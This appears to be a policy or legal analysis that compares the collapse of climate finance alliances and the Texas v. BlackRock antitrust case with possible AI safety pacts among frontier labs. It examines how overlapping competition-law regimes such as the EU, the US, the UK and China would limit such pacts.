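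The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and Canadian banks followed. The alliance loosened its guidance in April 2025, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) notes, but the British banks HSBC and Barclays still left that summer. The alliance closed on 3 October 2025 after a vote by its remaining members. Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reports that its guidance on setting targets remains public for banks to use individually.

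All three groups kept or replaced the parts of their work that did not commit companies to a common goal by a set date. In this respect they now look more like the Seoul commitments, under which each lab writes its own thresholds, than the common-threshold agreement.

### Texas v. BlackRock

The only major antitrust case about the alliances is against three asset managers. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, and two more states joined in January 2025. The states' theory has several steps, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) sets out:

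1. The three managers hold shares in nine competing American coal producers. Together they own between about 25% and 34% of seven of them.
2. All three joined NZAM in 2021, BlackRock and Vanguard on the same day. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change. The states argue that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by producing less coal.
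3. The managers then used their influence. BlackRock and State Street voted against directors whose companies had not disclosed enough about climate risk, and Vanguard met the managers of at least four producers.
4. Between 2019 and 2022, the producers' output fell by 18% to 19%, while prices rose by 21% to 25%. In one of the two coal markets at issue, privately owned producers increased their output by 6%.

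On this theory, the managers profited from the higher prices as shareholders. The states also allege that the managers pressed the coal companies to disclose how much they planned to produce, which would have let competitors adjust to one another's plans.

On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle refused to dismiss the federal antitrust claims. At that stage he had to accept the states' factual allegations as true. He found no direct evidence of an agreement, because joining a climate initiative is a commitment to the public and "not necessarily a commitment by Defendants to each other". But he thought the states had alleged enough circumstantial evidence, including similar conduct, a financial motive and a shared moral motive to fight climate change. He called the question "a close call" and added that moral motives do not excuse an antitrust violation.

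The judge applied the rule of reason, so the states will have to show harm to competition. He would have condemned outright an agreement among competitors to reduce output in their own industry, but these investors had allegedly agreed to press companies in another industry, and no court had dealt with such an arrangement before.

The evidence of harm is open to dispute. Overall coal output rose if the comparison starts in 2020 instead of 2019, because the pandemic had cut demand that year. The managers also argue that American coal production has been falling for decades. The judge left these questions for later and said the states might be unable to prove their case.

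Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. For five years it must not urge companies its American funds invest in to reduce their carbon emissions, or take part in any organisation that requires climate commitments from its members. The sum is tiny for a company that manages more than $10 trillion, so the settlement is weak evidence that Vanguard expected to lose. The settlement does show that leaving an alliance does not end the legal risk, since Vanguard had left NZAM more than three years earlier.

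BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they argued that claims on behalf of electricity buyers were too far removed from coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* (Jarvis, 2026) reported on 2 November that the judge had since narrowed the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska keep suing on behalf of residents who buy electricity. The judge has not ruled on whether the asset managers made an agreement.

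### European encouragement

European authorities were moving in the opposite direction. On 1 June 2023, a week after AXA, Allianz and SCOR left the insurance alliance, the European Commission adopted guidelines with a new chapter on sustainability agreements. The CMA published draft guidance on environmental agreements in February 2023 and the final version that October. It said it would count the benefits of climate change agreements to all UK consumers, even those who do not buy the product. This is unusually generous, because competition authorities normally ask whether the customers who bear the harm also receive the benefit.

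The insurers knew this guidance was coming, since the Commission had published its own draft in 2022. But the guidance could not protect them from an American lawsuit, and it did not clearly protect them in Europe because neither authority had approved the insurance alliance itself. When Munich Re left, it did not specify which country's law worried it. It may have been partly concerned about European law, so its departure is not simply a case of American law overriding European policy.

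### Why did the members leave?

Munich Re's departure is the best evidence of a real antitrust concern. It left the insurers' alliance six weeks before the attorneys general sent their letter, citing "material antitrust risks" because the alliance's members covered so much of the insurance market. It stayed in an alliance of asset owners whose members held a much smaller share of the world's assets. A company looking for an excuse to abandon climate cooperation would have had little reason to leave one alliance and stay in the other.

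Fear of losing in court explains the other departures less well. Wilkes reported that lawyers had assured some of the departing insurers that they were not breaking American antitrust law. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, also doubted that the accusations had merit. Members of the banking and asset management alliances were subject to the same antitrust laws and had also received threats and demands for information from Republican attorneys general, but few of them left in 2023. Industry sources told Wilkes that one difference is that American states are the main regulators of insurance, while federal agencies supervise most large banks and asset managers. The insurers were therefore facing officials from states whose goodwill they needed in their ordinary business.

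The attorneys general may have had less influence over insurers with little American business, but some of those insurers also left. They may have been following their larger competitors, since an alliance without AXA and Allianz is less useful to its remaining members.

The timing of the banks' departures also suggests political pressure. The Sherman Act did not change between October 2024 and January 2025, but Trump won the election in between. Political and legal pressure overlap here, because a new president also changes who enforces the law. Texas sued the asset managers three weeks after the election, and in May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states. A bank could reasonably have thought a lawsuit was becoming more likely, even if the suit was no more likely to succeed. However, the departures continued after the alliance loosened its guidance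 in April 2025, which should have reassured a bank worried mainly about antitrust law.

BlackRock had a more specific reason to placate Republican officials. Texas had blacklisted it under a 2021 law. According to *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026), the law barred state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. In March 2024 a Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock. That was less than 0.1% of the assets BlackRock managed, but other states were withdrawing money too. Texas removed BlackRock from the list in 2025, after it had left NZAM and scaled back its role in Climate Action 100+. In May 2026 the state's governor joined BlackRock's chief executive to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Leaving the climate alliances thus helped BlackRock win back the state's favour, but Texas has continued to sue it.

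Weak commercial interest made leaving easier. No American insurer had ever joined the insurance alliance, and Jones asked how much its members "were really getting out of it". In October 2025, TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reported that 61% of the banks it assessed had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. None had committed to end all business dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity. But some companies were still interested in climate policy. On the day it left, SCOR announced new limits on insuring gas fields and Arctic oil exploration. When NZAM relaunched, the American managers T. Rowe Price and Wellington signed up through their European and UK entities, according to Bloomberg's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026). They would have had no reason to sign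 up if they had seen no commercial value in membership anywhere.

The record gives little support to the idea that antitrust law was just an excuse for the insurers that left. Of the 15 that had left by early June 2023, only Munich Re explained its decision publicly. Companies that wanted an excuse would presumably have mentioned the law.

A company can also leave because of a legal risk that its lawyers consider small. Suppose an insurer values its membership at $1 million and thinks there is a 1% chance that staying will lead to a lawsuit costing it $300 million. (These figures are invented.) The expected cost of staying is $3 million, so it leaves. The departures therefore show that for many companies the combined legal and political risks outweighed the benefits of membership, but not that the members thought the alliances were illegal.

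### How similar is an AI safety pact?

| | Climate alliances | AI safety pact |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 30 insurers, nearly 150 banks and more than 325 asset managers | Four labs, or six in the summit variant |
| Who might lose | Fossil fuel producers, and their customers if prices rise | Customers waiting for better models, and possibly suppliers of chips and data centres |
| Government support | The UN and some European authorities, against opposition from Republican states and later the US government | Encouragement from some governments, but no exemption or treaty |
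| Public justification | Broad scientific agreement, but a partisan issue in the United States | Recent incidents and support in both American parties, but disagreement about the size of the risk |
| Cost of leaving | Low | Possibly high if the lab values the pact, but leaving could also win it customers |

The small number of labs would make an agreement easier to negotiate but more fragile. Fifteen insurers could leave the alliance and the others could still use its method for measuring emissions. But if one of four labs left the pacing agreement and resumed training at full speed, the other three would have to let it overtake them or leave too.

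The labs would also have a weaker legal position than the asset managers. The three managers did not promise one another anything in writing, and they allegedly pressured a different industry. Under the pacing agreement, competitors would expressly promise to limit their own development. A judge could find that promise illegal without the evidence about prices and production that the states need in the coal case. The labs' shared concern about safety might count against them, since Judge Kernodle treated a shared moral motive as evidence that the managers had agreed.

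The companies that stood to lose from the climate alliances had powerful allies. Coal, oil and gas are important to several of the states that took action, and their elected attorneys general had made opposition to sustainable investing a political cause. A pacing agreement could provoke similar opposition if it reduced demand for data centres. Bernd quotes an estimate that American investment in data centres could reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, and says BlackRock is investing in Texas, both in data centres and in the gas plants that power them. The threat-sharing agreement would be much less likely to attract such opposition because it has no obvious losers.

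Support from the White House might not stop such a campaign either. State attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases, and they acted against the insurers while a Democrat was president. The UN's support gave the alliances no legal protection. A federal statute such as the Banks-Schiff bill could help the labs far more than political support, because it would also limit claims under state antitrust law.

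It is hard to say whether the labs' justification for cooperating is stronger than the climate alliances'. Scientists agree more widely about climate change than about the danger of advanced AI. But climate damage accumulates over decades, and no single insurance policy causes much of it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim and culprit. Neither justification would help much in an American court. In the UK, the CMA reserved its most generous approach for agreements on climate change, so the labs could not simply rely on it. The justification matters more politically. Republicans and Democrats have both sponsored legislation to protect AI safety cooperation, and this shared support would make it harder for one party's attorneys general to turn opposition into a national cause.

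The insurers gave up little by leaving because they could keep their own climate policies. A lab could also keep its own safety policy after leaving a pact, but it would then bear the commercial cost of being slower than its rivals. If a lab thinks the pacing agreement is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a 1% risk of a $300 million lawsuit should not make it leave. The labs might therefore tolerate more legal risk than the insurers did. But competitive temptation is a greater threat to a pacing agreement than it was to the climate alliances, because a lab that broke a limit on training could gain a valuable lead, while an insurer gained few customers by leaving its alliance.

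The asset managers could also divide their commitments by territory, as T. Rowe Price and Wellington did. Labs could similarly divide the common-threshold agreement by territory, but not a limit on training.

The analogy is closest for a European lab with American customers. American antitrust law was foreign law for AXA and Allianz, and each could reduce its exposure by leaving the alliance and still do business in the United States. The French lab in the summit variant might likewise leave the pact, even if the European Commission supported it.

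The European Commission is the foreign authority American labs have to worry about. It can't claim treble damages, and its members don't run for election, so a threat from it might alarm the labs less than the attorneys general's letter alarmed the insurers. But the Commission also regulates the labs under the AI Act, much as the states regulate insurers. A lab facing an inquiry into its safety incidents might abandon a pact the Commission disliked before any competition case began.

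## Does the strictest regime set the limit for everyone?

A worldwide agreement is lawful everywhere only if every state whose competition law covers it permits it. If the agreement cannot exclude a territory, the whole agreement is unlawful in any state that prohibits it. For mergers this legal limit is also a practical one, because large companies must usually obtain clearance before they combine. Labs can sign a safety pact without clearance, so they also have to consider who would act against them and what they would lose. The greatest risk to American labs may be lawsuits by American customers rather than action by the European Commission.

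### The intersection argument

Suppose that state 1 permits a set of agreements, P₁, state 2 permits a set P₂, and so on for all n states with jurisdiction. A worldwide agreement is lawful everywhere only if it lies in all of these sets, which mathematicians call their intersection:

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

An agreement must be lawful in every state whose competition law applies to it, so adding another state can narrow the labs' options but not widen them. Making no agreement is always lawful unless some state orders the labs to cooperate.

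The law professor Andrew Guzman developed this argument, without the notation, in *Is International Antitrust Possible?* (1998), which concludes that if countries can apply their laws abroad, "the toughest law is the binding law". A country can enforce its law against foreign companies only if they own assets or do enough business there. A country without such leverage may forbid an agreement but can do little about it, so its law does not affect the global ceiling. That ceiling is the most cooperation that companies can undertake without breaking the law of any state able to punish them.

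There may be no single strictest regime, since a country can be strict about one thing and lenient about another. *The Case for International Antitrust* (Guzman, 2003) describes the combined result as "a medley of the strictest elements of each national regime". Suppose country A lets labs jointly delay releasing their models for up to 90 days but forbids them to discuss unreleased models. Country B allows the discussions but limits joint delays to 30 days. To be lawful in both countries, an agreement must limit delays to 30 days and exclude the discussions, which is stricter than either country's own rules.

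Overlapping jurisdiction would restrict companies even if every country had the same law, because officials can judge the same facts differently. If three authorities each have an independent 80% chance of accepting an agreement, the chance that all three accept it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

### Why a country might forbid an agreement that helps the world

Guzman also explains why countries might choose different rules. He assumes that a government counts only its own companies' profits and its own customers' losses. A country that buys more of a product than it makes would then prefer stricter competition law than a country that mostly exports it. By this reasoning, the EU would be stricter than the United States about a pact among frontier labs, because Europe has few such labs and many of their customers.

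Suppose a shared safety test saves the labs €1 billion in duplicated work but costs customers €600 million because some models arrive later. (These figures are invented.) The world gains a net €400 million. A country with 5% of the labs' profits and 30% of the customers gains €50 million and loses €180 million, so it forbids the agreement. Because the agreement is worldwide, the labs have to give it up, and everyone else loses the benefit.

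This calculation leaves out the main benefit of a safety pact, which is preventing harm. If the test also prevents €1 billion of damage from dangerous models, and 15% of it would have fallen on the same country, that country avoids €150 million of damage. It ends up €20 million better off, so it should permit the agreement. But the economic model describes which laws governments would choose. Officials don't repeat the calculation each time they apply Article 101, and they may give little weight to accidents that never happen.

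Guzman thought a country that benefits from strict rules would accept looser ones only in return for something else, such as a trade concession. To get the EU to tolerate an AI safety agreement, the American government might offer Europeans secure access to American models. Earlier in 2026, however, it barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models.

### The Brussels effect

The EU can also influence what companies do outside its territory without a treaty. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this process its name, and Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out five conditions for it:

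- The EU has a large market that companies do not want to lose.
- It has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
- Companies cannot divide their conduct by territory, or would gain too little by doing so.

The last condition determines whether a European rule spreads. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply with EU chemicals law, wherever it sold the products, because one production process is cheaper than several. Film distributors, by contrast, can give DVDs different region codes and release them on different terms in each market. An employer can likewise follow European rules on working hours in Europe and other rules elsewhere.

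Guzman's argument is about legal obligation, since companies must obey every law that covers them. Bradford explains why a company might follow the EU's rule even for customers outside Europe. The EU probably meets her first, second and fourth conditions in AI. It is less certain to be strict with a safety pact, since the Commission's president has said she wants to support the industry's efforts to pace development.

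### GE and Honeywell

General Electric's attempt to buy Honeywell in 2001 is the best-known case of a European authority blocking a deal that the United States had allowed. Both companies were American, and the deal was worth $42 billion. The Justice Department accepted it in May on condition that the companies sold some businesses, but the European Commission prohibited it on 3 July. As Bradford points out, two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another, so the Commission's decision ended the deal worldwide.

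The Commission feared, among other things, that GE would sell its jet engines together with Honeywell's aircraft electronics and shut out competitors. In 2005 the Court of First Instance rejected that part of the reasoning but upheld the prohibition on other grounds. The companies had abandoned the deal more than four years before the judgment, so even a complete win for GE could not have brought it back.

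Merger control provides some broader evidence of this pattern. *The International Antitrust Paradox* (Hartley, 2026) presents a model in which the authority that imposes the strictest remedy or prohibition determines the global outcome. Hartley's data on large cross-border mergers suggest that a small group of authorities has disproportionate influence. A company therefore has to focus mainly on those few, even if it must notify many more.

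### A shipping alliance that China stopped

In June 2013 three container lines, Maersk of Denmark, MSC of Switzerland and CMA CGM of France, announced the P3 Network, a plan to run 255 ships together on the main routes between Asia, Europe and North America. According to Skadden (2014), they would keep their sales and marketing separate, but they still needed approval from several authorities, including South Korea's.

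The American and European authorities let the plan proceed. The Federal Maritime Commission's *P3 Agreement Clears FMC Regulatory Review* (2014) announced that the agreement could take effect in the United States on 24 March, over one commissioner's dissent. On 3 June the European Commission told the companies it would not open an investigation. China's Ministry of Commerce, which reviewed mergers at the time, prohibited the plan on 17 June. The companies ended P3 the same day, as Marine Link (2014) reported.

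The ministry worried about concentration on the Asia-Europe route. In the Federal Maritime Commission's *Commissioner Doyle on P3 Final Decision*, an American commissioner says China held to a 30% limit on market share and found that P3 would control up to 47% of that route. The ministry also objected to a planned joint operations centre, which traditional shipping alliances did not have, according to Marine Link's *Precisely Why China Pulled the Plug on P3* (2014).

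P3 is a weaker example of the intersection argument than it looks, because the authorities were not all judging the same thing. Mondaq's *China's MOFCOM Blocks P3 Alliance Despite EU/US Non-Opposition* explains that each considered the effects on its own market. The American regulator had no jurisdiction over the route between Asia and Europe, and the Chinese ministry did not assess the one between Europe and North America. China also treated P3 as a merger, which let it consider matters other than competition, while the other two authorities applied their rules on cooperation between independent companies.

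The companies might have kept the Atlantic part of the plan, which China had not assessed, but they evidently thought a partial network was not worth having. P3 therefore ended everywhere for commercial reasons as well as because of Chinese law. Maersk's *The P3 Network will not be implemented following decision by China* (2014) said the decision would not materially affect the group's expected result for that year. This is only weak evidence that P3 was worth little, because DW reported that the network was not due to start until late 2014.

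Maersk and MSC soon agreed on a smaller alliance, called 2M, which began in 2015 without CMA CGM or a joint operations centre. China's refusal had therefore limited how closely the companies could cooperate, but Maersk and MSC could still share ships. Labs might similarly have to replace a joint body that controlled releases with one that only published a test.

GE and Honeywell needed clearance before they could combine, and so did the three shipping lines in China. The pacing agreement would not need clearance, because authorities mostly challenge such agreements after companies have made them. The labs could start slowing down as soon as they signed, and an authority would then have to notice the agreement, decide that the case was worth its time, collect evidence and defend its decision in court. The intersection argument still identifies which agreements are lawful everywhere, but it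 doesn't predict which ones companies will risk making.

### Can the labs leave one territory out?

The labs could limit the common-threshold agreement to releases outside the EU. If a model failed the shared test, each lab would decide alone whether to sell it in Europe. The EU's objection would then affect only the European part of the agreement. The American soda ash producers did something similar when the Commission refused to approve their joint sales, and kept selling jointly in other countries.

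This would solve a legal problem but reduce safety somewhat. A model withheld from customers in Ohio because it is too dangerous could still be sold in Lyon, and people elsewhere might get access to it through a European reseller. If a lab published the model's files in Europe, anyone in the world could download them. The exception would matter less if each lab independently decided to withhold the model from Europe too. But the Commission would be suspicious if all four labs always made the same decision, so each lab would need evidence of its own reasons.

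A cap on training is much harder to divide by market. In theory, a lab could train one model within the cap for most of the world and a larger one for Europeans, but it would have to pay for both, and building the larger model would defeat the purpose of the cap. Bradford gives a similar example from aviation. The EU planned to charge airlines for emissions over an entire flight to Europe. An airline could have reduced the charge by stopping on an Atlantic island, but few passengers would have wanted the stop.

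The threat-sharing agreement is also difficult to divide by jurisdiction, because a lab's security team cannot ignore a warning when working on the European version of a model. This matters little if every relevant state permits the exchange, which is likely if the labs share only technical information.

### What would a lab weigh?

A lab that is unsure whether a pact is lawful might compare the benefit of joining with the risk in each legal system. If B is the benefit, pᵢ the probability of an adverse result in system i, and Lᵢ the cost of that result, the lab comes out ahead on average if:

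B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Suppose a two-year pacing agreement is worth €400 million to a lab, mainly because the lab can do more safety work without losing customers to faster rivals. The lab has no sales in China.

| Source of risk | Probability | Cost to the lab | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's SAMR | 100% | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| The UK's CMA | 5% | €200 million | €10 million |
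| European Commission | 10% | €1.8 billion | €180 million |
| American customers | 8% | €3 billion | €240 million |
| Total | | | €430.6 million |

The European cost is the fine from the earlier example, and the Chinese cost is roughly the ordinary maximum fine for a company without sales. The American cost assumes that the agreement causes €1 billion of losses to American customers, that a court triples the damages, and that the customers collect the full amount from this lab. The British cost and all the probabilities are invented.

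The lab stays out because the expected cost exceeds the benefit by €30.6 million. China is the strictest country in this example, since SAMR is certain to punish the lab, but it barely affects the decision. If SAMR did not punish the lab, the expected cost would still be €430 million. The United States is more lenient, since the lab escapes liability there 92% of the time, but if Congress barred the American claims, the expected cost would fall to €190.6 million and the lab would join. The American risk outweighs the Chinese one as long as the probability of losing in America is more than 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

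If a favourable letter from the Commission cut the European probability from 10% to 1%, the total would be €268.6 million, and the lab would join even without an American waiver.

The table leaves out the value of the agreement. If the Commission ordered the labs to stop after one year, the lab would also lose €200 million of the benefit it had expected. At a 10% probability, this adds €20 million to the expected cost. With the common-threshold agreement, the lab could give up the European part and keep the rest.

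The expected costs can be added together even if the risks are connected, but the total doesn't show how bad the worst outcome would be. Evidence from one investigation can prompt another, as it did with the shipping companies that confessed to price-fixing in the United States and later in China. A lab that lost everywhere would pay about €5 billion, so a cautious lab might stay out of the pact even if the benefit were somewhat larger than the expected cost. The calculation is also suitable only for a pact of uncertain legality. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, doesn't allow directors to knowingly break the law for profit.

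Legal exposure would differ from lab to lab. Google has business in China, so SAMR, China's competition regulator, could fine it far more than a lab with no Chinese sales. If the other three labs would not slow down without Google, Google's exposure to fines could prevent the pact even if the others thought the risk acceptable.

### Which regime is tightest for American labs?

American private litigation probably presents the most immediate risk. Customers can sue without persuading an official to act, and so can state attorneys general. The Buist plaintiffs took just six days to sue over an alleged pact. If 20 potential plaintiffs each had an independent 5% chance of suing, the chance of at least one suit would be about 64%, though this figure is only an illustration because real plaintiffs influence one another.

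Complainants also have a financial incentive. Werden and Froeb (2019) write that American antitrust agencies often leave complainants to bring their own cases, and that triple damages can make this "a terrific investment". They were discussing claims against dominant companies, but the same damages are available against companies that make an unlawful agreement. Werden and Froeb think complaining to the European Commission is usually a good investment too.

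There are reasons to expect more trouble from Brussels. American customers who sue have to prove that they lost money, which could be very hard if the missing product is a model that nobody trained. The Commission can impose a fine without proving any customer's loss, and labs that defended their agreement by its benefits would have to prove those benefits under Article 101(3). An American lawsuit is more likely to begin, but a Commission case might be more likely to succeed once begun. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, because neither place has a decided case about AI pacing.

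The answer also depends on the agreement. The EU may be stricter about the common-threshold agreement, because its guidelines on technical standards favour voluntary tests, whereas American courts would probably weigh the agreement's benefits. But the labs can leave Europe out of that agreement. A pacing agreement risks prohibition in both places, and the labs cannot limit it to one of them. The American risk is especially serious because courts there can award triple damages.

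If Congress passed the Banks-Schiff bill and the labs met its conditions, the Commission would become the largest risk in the table. An American waiver would still help the labs, but only until the risk from the Commission stopped them from going further. For the Chinese lab in the summit variant, SAMR may be the main concern from the start. The French lab would have to worry about both the Commission and the United States, where it has customers, much like the European insurers in the climate alliance.

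### What could raise the limit?

Competition authorities have limited staff and investigate only some of the agreements they could prohibit, so an agreement that is unlawful somewhere can still continue for years. But the labs could not treat an authority's inaction as permission. In the EU, the five-year limitation period for fines on a continuing infringement starts only when the infringement ends. In 2021, the Commission fined carmakers for collusion on diesel technology that had ended in 2014.

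Enforcement may also become more common. *Rethinking Decentralized Antitrust Regimes*, a law article, argues that more developing countries are becoming able to prosecute multinational companies and that the strictest of them can set a world standard. It recommends that the United States do more to coordinate competition law internationally. Fox's *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism* (2000), however, describes a race to the top as well as a modest race to the bottom. Fox thinks another problem is that national authorities disregard their neighbours and the burden of too many overlapping systems. If she is right, authorities could remove some conflicts by consulting one another earlier.

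A state's guidance can widen the range of agreements it permits, or at least make the limits clearer. This helps with a worldwide pact only if that state was one of the obstacles. A favourable letter from the CMA would not save a pacing agreement that the Commission intended to prohibit. The oil companies in the International Energy Agency's sharing system could prepare to cooperate because both the American government and the Commission had cleared them.

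Governments can also avoid the problem by each imposing the same limit on their own labs, which leaves no agreement between competitors to prohibit. Under competition law, any country with enough leverage can block a private pact, even if other countries want it. With separate safety laws, a country that wants slower development can at least slow the labs under its control.

Safety legislation could reverse the effect of the strictest regime. The strictest competition law would stop the labs from slowing down together, but the strictest safety law would slow development, because a lab subject to two safety laws must satisfy the more demanding one. Suppose the EU allowed a lab to sell a model in Europe only if it had waited 60 days before using the previous model to build it. If the lab intended to train only one version, it would probably wait before building it, so customers in America and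 Asia would wait too.

But the Brussels effect has limits here too. A lab could keep selling an older model in Europe, or leave the market if waiting cost it more than its European sales were worth. Bradford found that EU recycling rules had little influence on American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in the EU. The American government has since threatened tariffs over European digital rules, although Bradford had thought that foreign governments could do little about the EU's regulatory power.
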